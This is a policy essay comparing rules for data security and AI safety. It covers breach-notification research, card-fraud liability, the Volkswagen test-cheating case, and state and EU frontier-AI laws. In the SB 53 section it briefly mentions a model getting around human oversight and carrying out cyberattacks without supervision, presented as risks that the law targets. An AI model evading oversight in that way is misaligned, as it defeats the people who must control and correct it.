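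The chief executive of UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, told Congress in 2024 that attackers had got into Change Healthcare's systems through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, although company policy required it on such systems.

These studies have two main weaknesses. First, 11 of the 18 came from industry, and in some, companies tested their own products. Woods and Seymour are somewhat reassured that the top-ranked measures are hard to sell. Second, most of the studies show only a correlation. Marsh looked at one measure at a time, so a company that hardens its systems may have fewer claims because it also does everything else well.

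Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a security measure matters more than whether it has it, which fits the hospital studies of security tools and encryption. They also conclude that requiring specific measures is therefore unlikely to reduce risk. I think this goes too far, because a rule can require an organisation to protect every account or install an update by a certain date, as well as to own a product. Woods and Seymour object to fixed deadlines for updates because attackers use only about 5% of known flaws, so a general deadline would waste effort. That objection supports setting deadlines only for the flaws attackers use.

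Israeli companies show the same difference between having safeguards and using them well. Gandal and colleagues looked at companies that had all six basic measures, including a strong password policy and software that detects intruders. Among those that said they had fully implemented the government's security guide, 47% had dealt with an attack in the past year, compared with 65% of those that had not. Among companies without all six measures, the rates differed little (38% against 41%). The estimate for all six measures together can't show which ones matter. In the survey, a strong password policy could include regular password changes, which Stevens and colleagues consider harmful.

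### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, a UK government scheme, is a small prescriptive standard covering firewalls, secure settings, updates, access control and malware protection. Firms need it to win some government contracts. For the basic certificate, a firm fills in a questionnaire that an outside body reviews. A higher level adds a technical test.

The best-known study of the scheme had encouraging results, but it was hypothetical. According to Woods and Seymour, researchers invented four companies and drew 200 known software flaws at random. The flaws could have affected the companies in 137 cases, and the scheme's measures fully or partly dealt with 98.5% of those. But the researchers assumed that the companies installed updates on time, which many real companies don't do, and real attackers don't choose flaws at random.

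The UK government also promotes the scheme by saying that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. If the controls caused this whole difference, similar organisations without them would make about 12 claims for every one made by those with them. The best single measure in Marsh's study had a ratio of less than six, and even that probably overstates the measure's effect, because careful companies also do other things well.

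Firms that choose certification differ from those that don't. They include government suppliers, firms whose customers ask for a certificate, and firms with someone who can put the requirements into practice. Smaller UK firms that certify their whole organisation can also get cyber insurance included, and firms insured this way may be less likely to claim than those that bought insurance because they were worried. A better estimate would come from comparing firms that certified only because a contract required it with similar suppliers whose contracts didn't.

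The true effect could still be large, since the scheme covers updates and secure settings, the two areas with the best evidence. But a regulator can't use the 92% figure to predict what would happen if it required every firm to take part.

### HHS's proposed Security Rule

HHS's January 2025 proposal would largely end the distinction between "required" and "addressable" safeguards and make nearly all of them mandatory. The table compares its main additions with the evidence.

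| Proposed duty | Evidence for it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| List all equipment and map the network every year | Indirect, but a hospital can't secure a machine it has forgotten | Compare the list with a scan of the network |
| Remove unneeded software and close unneeded connections | The strongest of any measure | Scan from the internet, then from inside |
| Fix critical flaws within 15 days and serious ones within 30 | Strong for fast updates, but attackers never use most flaws | Scan for old software |
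| Multi-factor authentication | Very strong for single accounts, weaker for whole organisations | Look for accounts and systems without it |
| Encrypt stored data and data in transit | Good against stolen laptops, little use against an intruder with a password | Check each device |
| Scan for weaknesses every six months and hire testers to try to break in every year | Little direct evidence, and the card scanners varied widely | Repeat some of the tests |
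| Audit compliance every year | Weak if the organisation audits itself | Repeat some of the audits |

The proposal fits the evidence much better than the current rule, which doesn't mention multi-factor authentication by name or set any deadline for updates. The proposal's weakest part is the annual audit, because an organisation could audit itself and would not normally have to send OCR the result. Hospitals' audits could therefore end up as unreliable as the defence contractors' scores. The break-in tests are more promising because a tester who gets into the records has found a weakness, even if the organisation's paperwork is in order.

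HHS estimated that the changes would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. It calculated that they would pay for themselves if they cut the number of people affected by breaches by 7% to 16%. Achieving that reduction would depend heavily on preventing a few huge breaches like the one at Change Healthcare.

Counting breaches instead of people makes the target much harder to meet. At the hypothetical $14 million per breach used earlier, 800 large breaches a year cost $11.2 billion, so the rule would have to prevent more than half of them to justify spending $6 billion a year. The real target is probably lower, because this estimate leaves out smaller breaches and attacks that disrupt care without exposing data. Still, the evidence on mandates gives little reason to expect breaches to fall by half.

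Hospital groups object to the cost, especially for rural hospitals, and to having only about eight months to comply after HHS publishes a final rule. They also point out that many of the largest breaches happen at contractors and insurers. In February 2025 a coalition of hospital and health technology groups asked the Trump administration to withdraw the proposal. The objection to the deadline is reasonable, since a hospital may have to replace scanners and other equipment that can't run modern security software. The breaches at contractors are a better argument for applying the rule to them, as HHS proposed, than for dropping it.

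HHS has moved its target for final action from May 2026 to July 2027. Even if it meets that date, organisations wouldn't have to comply until about March 2028, more than three years after the proposal and 25 years after the original rule.

### Naming safeguards or leaving them open

The main argument against naming specific safeguards in rules is that they are slow to change. If HHS had required particular products or password practices in 2003, hospitals might still be following them. The phrase "reasonable and appropriate" hasn't gone out of date, but OCR has to argue over its meaning in each case, usually only after a breach.

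HHS could avoid part of this problem by setting the duty in the rule and letting another body update the details. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a public list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. Woods and Seymour credit it with helping organisations decide which updates matter most. A rule could give hospitals a set number of days to fix any flaw on the list that affects their systems. This would avoid most of the effort wasted under a general deadline, and the list would change as attackers moved to other flaws. The rule wouldn't help against flaws nobody has discovered yet or an employee who gives away a password.

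OCR could check compliance with part of such a rule without waiting for a breach or asking for documents. Rahaman and colleagues checked 1,203 websites with a tool designed to make as few requests as possible. A similar tool could look for outdated software and exposed databases at thousands of hospitals and clinics. It could not check anything inside their networks, including how they store records, so OCR would still need to visit some of them.

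## Rules that act on outcomes: disclosure duties, liability for losses and performance limits

Even a regulator with good scanning tools has to decide which safeguards matter. An outcome-based rule leaves that decision to the organisation and makes it pay when something goes wrong. A hospital can't avoid that payment by writing a document, as it could with the fine for a missing risk analysis. But the payment has to be large enough to notice and fall on someone who could have prevented the harm.

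### What publicity costs a breached company

Breach-notification laws are the outcome-based rules that researchers have studied most in data security. California's took effect in 2003, and every state had one by 2018. A breached company has to pay for letters, call centres and often credit monitoring for the people affected. Legislators also expected a breached company to lose customers, which would give every company a reason to protect its data better.

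Evidence that companies lose customers after a breach is hard to find. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tracked revenue at 302 stores of a US retailer over the 20 weeks around its announcement of a large breach. Revenue didn't fall overall, or among the larger or smaller stores. The study covered only one retailer and didn't include legal bills or the cost of repairs.

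Older evidence is consistent with this. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) cites a study in which share prices fell by 0.6% on the day a company disclosed a privacy breach and soon recovered. The owner of TJ Maxx reported costs of $178 million after a breach of more than 47 million customer records, or less than $4 a record. A year later, its quarterly profit was up 47%.

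Hospitals advertise more after a breach, which suggests they worry about their reputation. But their patients are probably even less likely to leave than a shop's customers, because the nearest alternative may be an hour away or outside the patient's insurance plan.

Disclosure has worked better in other fields. Romanosky and colleagues describe research finding that when restaurants had to disclose their hygiene quality, inspection scores rose and food poisoning became less common. When the federal government began publishing factories' toxic emissions, the companies whose share prices fell most then cut their emissions the most. In both cases people could compare businesses using a figure that reflected each one's usual conduct. Patients who receive a breach letter learn about a single event, which can happen to a careful hospital and not to a careless one.

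### Identity theft after the notification laws

Romanosky and colleagues tested whether the laws helped people using identity theft reports that victims made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. They did not count breaches because companies report far more of them once a law requires it, which could make a successful law look like a failure.

Romanosky and colleagues compared states before and after they adopted breach notification laws, using half-yearly data for each state from 2002 to 2009. The laws were associated with a 5.7% fall in identity theft reports (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). When the researchers used thefts per 100,000 people instead of percentage changes, the estimate was about 4% and no longer significant at the 5% level. *State Data Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2009) reports that an earlier version of the study, with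 data to 2007, found a fall of only 2%. The final journal version gives 6.1%.

The abstract describes this as a fall in identity theft "caused by data breaches", but the calculation used all reported identity theft, including cases that began with a stolen wallet. In the surveys the paper cites, about a quarter to a third of the cases with a known source came from data held by businesses. If the laws affected only those cases, a 5.7% fall in the total would mean they prevented about a fifth of them.

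That seems a lot for laws that depend partly on people reading breach letters. In one survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored such a letter. After a breach at the data broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected took up the free credit monitoring.

The timing also suggests that better security at companies was not the main reason for the fall. Identity theft was about 3% lower a year after a law took effect, but the estimates for six months and for eighteen months or more were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If companies had installed better defences, the benefit should have grown as the new systems came into use. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people may have taken more care for a while and then stopped paying attention to the letters. Stricter laws had no larger effect.

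Few victims of identity theft report it to the FTC, which received about 248,000 reports in 2005, while a survey estimated 8.9 million victims for that year. A notification law might make victims more likely to report, which would hide part of its benefit. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting how often local newspapers mentioned identity theft, and their result held up.

### Counting breaches instead

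If breach notification laws improve security, they should reduce breaches. Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, tested this with Privacy Rights Clearinghouse data for the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 2005 to 2019. They found no significant fall in the number of breaches or records exposed. The result was the same when they separated hacking from employee mistakes and when they looked only at laws that let victims sue.

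They call these results "precisely estimated nulls", meaning that the data can rule out an effect that matters, but the margins of error are too wide for that. The estimated change in the number of breaches is a fall of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 21% rise. For records exposed, the interval runs from a fall of about 70% to a more than fourfold rise.

The test for a negligible effect was also very lenient, since it included any change smaller than 36% of the ordinary variation in the data. The number of records exposed varies so much across states and years that a law could cut it by 80% and the change would still count as negligible.

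Vaaler and Greenwood faced the reporting problem that Romanosky and colleagues avoided. Fourteen states began publishing lists of breaches during the period, which made breaches there easier to find. The result held when they excluded breaches sourced from state attorneys general, and when they looked only at health care, where most of the data come from HHS. The health care check is less informative than it looks, though, because HITECH imposed a national notification duty in 2009, and state laws adopted after that could add little for hospitals.

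The longer study reproduced the early benefit for identity theft, a fall of about 5% in reports for 2005 to 2010. Over the whole period to 2019, the estimated fall was 3%, with a range from 8% fewer reports to 2% more. That range includes the 5.7% fall that Romanosky and colleagues found, so the result is a reason to doubt that the benefit lasted but doesn't show that it disappeared.

Comparing states may also miss part of the effect. The laws apply according to where the customer lives, so a national retailer had to obey California's law in 2003, wherever it was based. If it improved its security everywhere, people in states without a law benefited too, and the difference between states shrank. Vaaler and Greenwood repeated their analysis without S&P 500 companies, because smaller firms are more likely to operate in only a few states, and still found no fall.

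Kim, Wang and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification*, followed firms instead of states and reached the opposite conclusion. Firms had significantly fewer breaches after a notification law applied to them, especially if they depended heavily on sensitive customer data. They were also more likely to appoint executives with IT backgrounds and to fix weaknesses in their computer controls.

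That last finding is useful because it measures what firms did, which doesn't depend on how many breaches came to light. Laws that make firms disclose breaches should also raise the number reported, which makes a fall harder to detect. But firms that handle a lot of customer data may have been improving their security anyway, and the results conflict with those of Vaaler and Greenwood. The laws probably led some firms to take security more seriously, but the evidence doesn't establish how many breaches this prevented.

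### Which parts of a notification law matter

State laws differ in whom a company must tell, how quickly, and what it may leave out. In *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, Kesari (2023) used FTC data from 2000 to 2020 to estimate how each provision affected identity theft reports.

He used synthetic control, which compares a state that adopted the provision with a weighted average of states without it. He chose the weights so that the average matched the state's identity theft rate in the years before the change. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rates after the change. Because states adopted the provisions in different years, he used a version that balances the fit for each state against the fit for all of them together.

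| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Duty to notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notifying people | −9.3% |
| Right of victims to sue | −3.4% |
| Duty to notify if a thief takes encrypted data together with the key | −11.5% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

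A state attorney general who is notified of a breach can investigate it, and a notified credit agency can watch for suspicious applications, even if the people affected ignore their own notices. This is consistent with how weak the evidence is that customers punish companies, and Kesari concludes that provisions relying on reputational damage are unlikely to work alone.

The rise in identity theft where companies had to report even low-risk breaches is more surprising. People who get too many letters may stop reading them. Kesari also suggests that exempting low-risk breaches encourages good security, since a company usually has to investigate a breach to show that the risk is low, and has a reason to prepare in advance to qualify. The extra letters may also have led more people to report identity theft that would have happened anyway, though Kesari sees little evidence for this.

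The individual figures are less reliable than the general pattern. The summary of results gives no margins of error, and the effects varied a lot from state to state. Kesari also estimated the effect of each provision separately, without controlling for the others. States often rewrite several provisions at once. If a state introduced a time limit and a duty to notify its regulator in the same year, the method would credit the same fall in identity theft to both, so the effects can't simply be added together.

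The studies differ partly because they measured different things:

| Study | What it measured | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft reports by state | 2002–2009 | 5.7% fall |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | Breaches and records exposed by state | 2005–2019 | No significant change |
| Vaaler and Greenwood | Identity theft reports by state | 2005–2019 | No significant change, after an early fall |
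| Kesari | Identity theft reports, by legal provision | 2000–2020 | From an 11.5% fall to a 4.9% rise |
| Kim and colleagues | Breaches at individual firms | Before and after each law | Significant fall |

HITECH's breach notification rule already requires notice to the regulator, sets a deadline and exempts low-risk breaches. If Kesari is right, HHS would do more good by acting on the notices than by requiring more letters.

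### Moving losses to whoever can prevent them

A notification law imposes a cost that is hard to predict. Rules for payment systems can be simpler, because every fraud involves a specific amount and they can assign that loss to a particular party.

Until 2015, American banks usually bore the loss when a criminal copied a card's magnetic stripe and used the copy in a shop. A chip prevents this by producing a new code for each purchase, but shops had little reason to buy chip readers to save the banks money. On 1 October 2015 the card networks changed their contracts so that a shop paid for counterfeit fraud if the customer's card had a chip and the shop could only read the stripe.

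The shop could still keep its old reader and accept the losses, but the payment depended on both the fraud and whether the shop had the safeguard. In the earlier hospital example, a fine designed this way needed to be only a quarter as large to change what the hospital bought.

Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud at shops that had upgraded was 87% lower than in September 2015. That is the figure for the shops that did what the networks wanted, and it covers only the kind of fraud that chips prevent. Federal Reserve figures for all card fraud are less encouraging:

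| Value of US card fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | −21% |
| Remote, such as online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | +34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | +6% |

Chips don't stop criminals from using stolen card numbers online, so those who could no longer use copied cards in shops had an obvious alternative. Some of the $1.17 billion rise would have happened anyway because people were shopping online more, so not all of it came from criminals switching from counterfeit cards. The liability shift reduced counterfeit card fraud as intended, but total fraud still rose.

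Britain has applied the same idea to scams in which victims are tricked into sending the money themselves, for example to a fake builder or investment firm. Many banks had refunded victims under a voluntary code. Since 7 October 2024 the Payment Systems Regulator has required them to refund most victims, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally, so the bank that gave the criminal an account also bears part of the loss.

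UK Finance, the banks' trade association, put losses to these scams at about £460 million in 2023 and £451 million in 2024. The duty applied for less than three months of 2024, so it can't explain much of that small fall. Losses in the first half of 2025 were about £257 million, 12% more than a year earlier. There was no immediate fall after the duty began, but this doesn't show that the duty failed, since a few large investment scams can move the total.

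The duty has gaps that criminals can use. It covers only payments between UK accounts, so it doesn't protect victims who send money abroad or move it to their own cryptocurrency account before passing it on. Criminals also use stolen card details, and UK Finance recorded about 2.6 million cases of this remote card fraud in 2024, 22% more than in 2023. Most of that increase came before the duty took effect, so it is evidence that criminals have other options, but not that the duty pushed them toward card fraud.

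The refunds are a clearer success. Victims who would have depended on their bank's goodwill now have a right to a refund, which is worth having even if the number of scams stays the same. But a rule that only compensates people is a form of insurance, and it will reduce fraud only if it also makes banks better at stopping it.

### Passing the test and failing on the road

Performance limits let a regulator act before harm occurs, because it measures something that predicts the harm. Coglianese, who developed the earlier classification of rules with Lazer, has since argued that the case for such limits rests more on theory than on evidence, and that firms may work to pass the test without achieving its purpose.

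Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests. American regulators limited the nitrogen oxides a car could emit and tested for them in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit.

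The test accurately measured emissions from a car on rollers. The deception came to light because researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in cars and drove them on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen model emitted 15 to 35 times the limit. The company gave regulators other explanations for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 what the software did. About 11 million cars worldwide had it.

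In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, on top of the cost of buying back or repairing cars. The sanction was large and the company could pay it, but cheating was attractive because the chance of getting caught was small while regulators measured emissions only in the laboratory. In the deterrence formula, s was close to zero for a firm whose cars passed. The European Union now also requires road tests for new models, which makes it harder for a car's software to detect a test.

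A security test could fail in the same way. If a hospital knows which systems the testers will attack and on what date, it can fix those and leave the rest, or put extra staff on duty for the week. Website owners can recognise a scanner that always connects from the same internet addresses and treat it differently from other visitors. A regulator would need to choose the time and target itself, and sometimes repeat a test without warning. Doctors could fairly object to surprise attacks on systems that keep patients alive, so the regulator might have to test copies of those systems or agree on times in advance.

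A hospital can also meet a performance limit honestly and still be insecure. The limit on how many staff click on a simulated phishing email covers only one route into the network, so a hospital that meets it may still have an unpatched remote-access system. Car emissions are easier to regulate this way because instruments can measure the harmful pollutant directly.

### Four conditions, and how health breaches measure up

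The payment rules and emissions limits suggest that an outcome-based rule works best when the harm is frequent, visible, traceable to whoever could have prevented it, and small enough for that party to pay for. Some kinds of health breach meet these conditions better than others, and a copied payment card is a useful comparison.

| Condition | Copied card used in a shop | Stolen clinic laptop | Records quietly copied by a hacker | Ransomware |
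|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Yes | Rare at any one clinic | Rare at any one clinic | Rare at any one clinic |
| Visible | Yes, on the cardholder's statement | Usually | Often not | Yes |
| Traceable | Yes, from the payment record | To the clinic, but seldom to later fraud | Seldom | Yes, for disrupted care |
| Within the payer's means | Usually | Usually | Often not, for small firms with many records | Often not, if patients come to harm |

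#### Frequent

A large shop sees fraud every week and can tell whether a new card reader has reduced it, but a single hospital rarely has a breach. Suppose one hospital has a 2% yearly risk of a breach, about the average in the older hospital studies, and a careless one has 4%. After ten years, 82% of hospitals like the first and 66% of hospitals like the second will have had no breach. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of good security, and a regulator that set a limit on breaches would mostly punish hospitals for bad luck.

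In Shavell's model, liability deters rare harms as effectively as common ones, as long as the firm judges the odds correctly. Romanosky and colleagues doubt that managers do, because some may think a breach so unlikely that they never weigh its cost.

#### Visible

A charge for each breach, like a limit on breaches, gives a hospital a reason not to look for intruders. Higher charges would therefore need to come with a heavier penalty for hiding a breach and credit for finding one early.

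#### Traceable

In a survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite, 56% of identity theft victims didn't know how the thief got their information. Congress's audit office examined 24 large breaches from 2000 to 2005 and could firmly link only four to later fraud.

Vaaler and Greenwood list US federal appeals court decisions that disagree about whether such victims can sue after a breach. In 2012 the court for New England rejected a suit by a plaintiff who could show only a risk of future harm, while in 2016 the Chicago court accepted an increased risk of fraud as an injury. In 2017 the Philadelphia court let people sue a health insurer over a stolen laptop because the unlawful disclosure was itself an injury under a federal credit reporting law. The Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* made it harder to sue over future risk alone.

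A fixed payment for each exposed record would remove the need to prove what a thief did with it, but the payment would be the same whether nobody used the record or its exposure ruined somebody's credit. Hospitals and their contractors could also still dispute who should pay when a contractor lost the data. For scams, Britain splits the cost between the bank that sent the money and the bank that received it, which is crude but gives both a reason to act.

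#### Within the payer's means

The breach at the billing company Comstar affected 585,621 people. At $100 each, it would have cost $58.6 million, which could bankrupt many such firms. Compulsory insurance would make the money available, but somebody would still have to check the firm's safeguards.

Laptop theft comes closest to meeting the conditions, which may partly explain why thefts reported on the breach portal fell so far after 2009. When hacking causes harm that is hard to see or trace, charging organisations for the outcome would reach too few of those responsible, so somebody has to check their defences before an attack.

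## AI safety rules and the early record of compliance

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws meant to catch dangers in advanced AI models before they cause serious harm. These laws leave most of the checking to the company that builds the model. The company assesses the dangers, writes down how it will limit them, and reports serious incidents to the authorities, which is roughly what HIPAA requires of a hospital.

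### What the four laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but developers there don't need a safety framework or an audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The EU AI Act's duties for new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

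| Duty or term | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | As in California | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
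| Safety framework (management-based) | Write, publish, follow, review yearly | Write, publish, follow | Write, publish, follow, update yearly | Write, follow, update, send to the EU's AI Office |
| Report on each new model (disclosure) | Publish by release | Publish by release | Publish before release | Send to the AI Office by release |
| Risks from the developer's own use of its models (disclosure) | Regular summaries to the state | Covered in the framework | Regular summaries to the state | Covered in the framework |
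| Incident report (disclosure triggered by an outcome) | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Outside check | None | None | Yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
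| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The "operations" are the calculations a computer performs while training the model. Their number gives a rough idea of how capable a model will be before anyone has tested it, so lawmakers use that number as a threshold.

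None of the four laws sets a performance limit, such as a maximum level of dangerous ability, and none specifies many safeguards. Under SB 53, a large developer must describe how it decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it protects the model from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also address the risk that a model used inside the company gets around human oversight. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human supervision.

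The developer has to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so it can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. A hospital has a similar reason to write a vague risk analysis, although OCR can at least reject one as inadequate.

The California Legislature acknowledges the law's limits in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025). Its stated intent is "to create more transparency", and it accepts that safety will depend partly on the developers. It adds that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California may then need further legislation.

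#### New York's regulator

New York's amended law is mostly a copy of California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal alert from the firm Wiley, describes the main differences, including the shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The other main difference is that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law and can write further rules.

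The New York Department of Financial Services' cybersecurity regulation was the only one of the four policies Grindal studied that was followed by a fall in breaches. *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, from Cybersecurity Law Report, says large developers must file a statement of who they are and who owns them before they develop or run a frontier model in the state, and will share the cost of administering those filings. That gives the department a list of the companies it oversees and some money that doesn't depend on the state budget. HIPAA doesn't make organisations register with OCR, though HITECH lets OCR spend the penalties and settlements it collects on enforcement.

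Borgia, a practitioner quoted in the same article, compares the AI framework with the security plan that defence contractors must write, though he thinks the framework puts more weight on assessing and reducing risk. The comparison isn't encouraging, given how unreliable some contractors' self-assessed scores turned out to be.

#### Illinois's auditors

Illinois has responded to that problem most directly. From 2028, it will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to verification.

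An auditor can compare what a developer promised with what it did, which is better than taking the developer's word. But the developer picks and pays the auditor, just as online shops pick and pay the lenient companies that scan their websites. A company can also pass an audit by keeping every promise in a weak framework. But Illinois requires developers to publish the results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so outsiders will be able to compare the auditors.

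#### Europe's code of practice

The AI Act states its duties for the most capable general-purpose models in broad terms. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that gives the detail. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a company may show compliance in other ways. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

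Under that chapter, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* criticizes the code for leaving the criteria for reporting unclear.

The Commission can demand information, get access to a model and order a recall. A recall would cost a developer far more than any fine under the American laws, just as losing a New York licence would cost a bank far more than a fine.

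#### The size of the fines

A company with $30 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 minutes. Even if California detected and punished every violation, a $1 million fine would not persuade the company to spend more than that to avoid one. At the EU's rate of 3% of revenue, the same company's fine would be $900 million.

Sources differ on the maximum penalty for repeat violations in New York. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives a cap of $1 million per violation, while Governor Kathy Hochul's December 2025 announcement gave $3 million for violations after the first. Neither figure changes the comparison much.

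These amounts don't include the damage a violation does to a company's reputation, or to its chances in court if someone sues over the harm. The AI rules also cover only a handful of companies, while OCR oversees hundreds of thousands.

### Attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't repeal a state law by itself, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, has opposed each federal move since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

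In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports one safety group's view that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. HIPAA, by contrast, lets states pass stricter privacy laws than the federal one.

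Congress hasn't adopted a federal standard, so the state laws stand. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in November's midterms, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Davis Wright Tremaine's lawyers argue that the three state laws already work as a national standard because they are so alike.

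### New York City's law on hiring software

The frontier laws are too new to have much of a record. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is the oldest comparable test in AI. It covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

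The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and racial group:

impact ratio = share of the group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects.

If the tool picks 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The city law doesn't set a minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies if it posts the figure. In theory, employers will avoid tools with embarrassing ratios, but this depends on them posting the ratios.

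For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required bias audits and notices to applicants. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% may not have broken the law. Some may not use such software. Others may have decided that theirs falls outside the law, which applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces a human decision. An employer can reach that conclusion by itself and needn't tell anyone. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Under HIPAA, a hospital must document its reasons for leaving out an addressable safeguard, which gives OCR a record to examine later, but the hiring law doesn't require employers to document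 why they think it doesn't apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection mostly waited for complaints, though it could have asked employers directly. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller reported that the department had received two complaints about hiring tools in its first two years of enforcement. Applicants seldom know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Those who tried might not have got through, since three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about such tools never reached the right department.

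The Comptroller's auditors then repeated the department's review of 32 companies' websites. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases. Like the students, the auditors were uncertain which tools the law covers, so some of these cases may not be violations. But the difference is large enough that it probably came mostly from how the checks were done.

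Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $1,500 after the first, so a year of unlawful use could cost an employer more than half a million dollars. But with two complaints in two years and one violation found, almost no employer had reason to expect such a fine.

### The published safety frameworks

AI developers have done better than New York's employers at publishing what they should. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published safety frameworks, most before any law required it, but the quality of those frameworks is more doubtful.

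SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, graded all twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Lily Stelling and colleagues drew up 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%.

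Nearly all of the frameworks lacked the same three things:

- a figure for how much risk the company would accept
- a level of capability at which it would pause development
- a systematic search for dangers that nobody has yet thought of

The low scores partly reflect the standard used. Engineers can use decades of records to estimate how often a reactor pump fails, but nobody has comparable data for a model that might help someone make a weapon. A missing pause threshold is harder to excuse, because a company can set one without knowing the exact probabilities. Without one, a regulator enforcing SB 53 has no commitment to pause that it can hold the company to.

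The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies' conduct more broadly. The highest overall grade in its December 2025 *AI Safety Index* was a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI that exceeds human ability. Like SaferAI, the institute wants stricter regulation, but the two reached similar conclusions using different methods.

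#### Whether companies keep to them

The closest thing to a systematic count covers a different set of promises, the voluntary commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their public conduct. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies got zero. The researchers could score only what companies disclosed, so some of those 11 may have had good security that they didn't describe.

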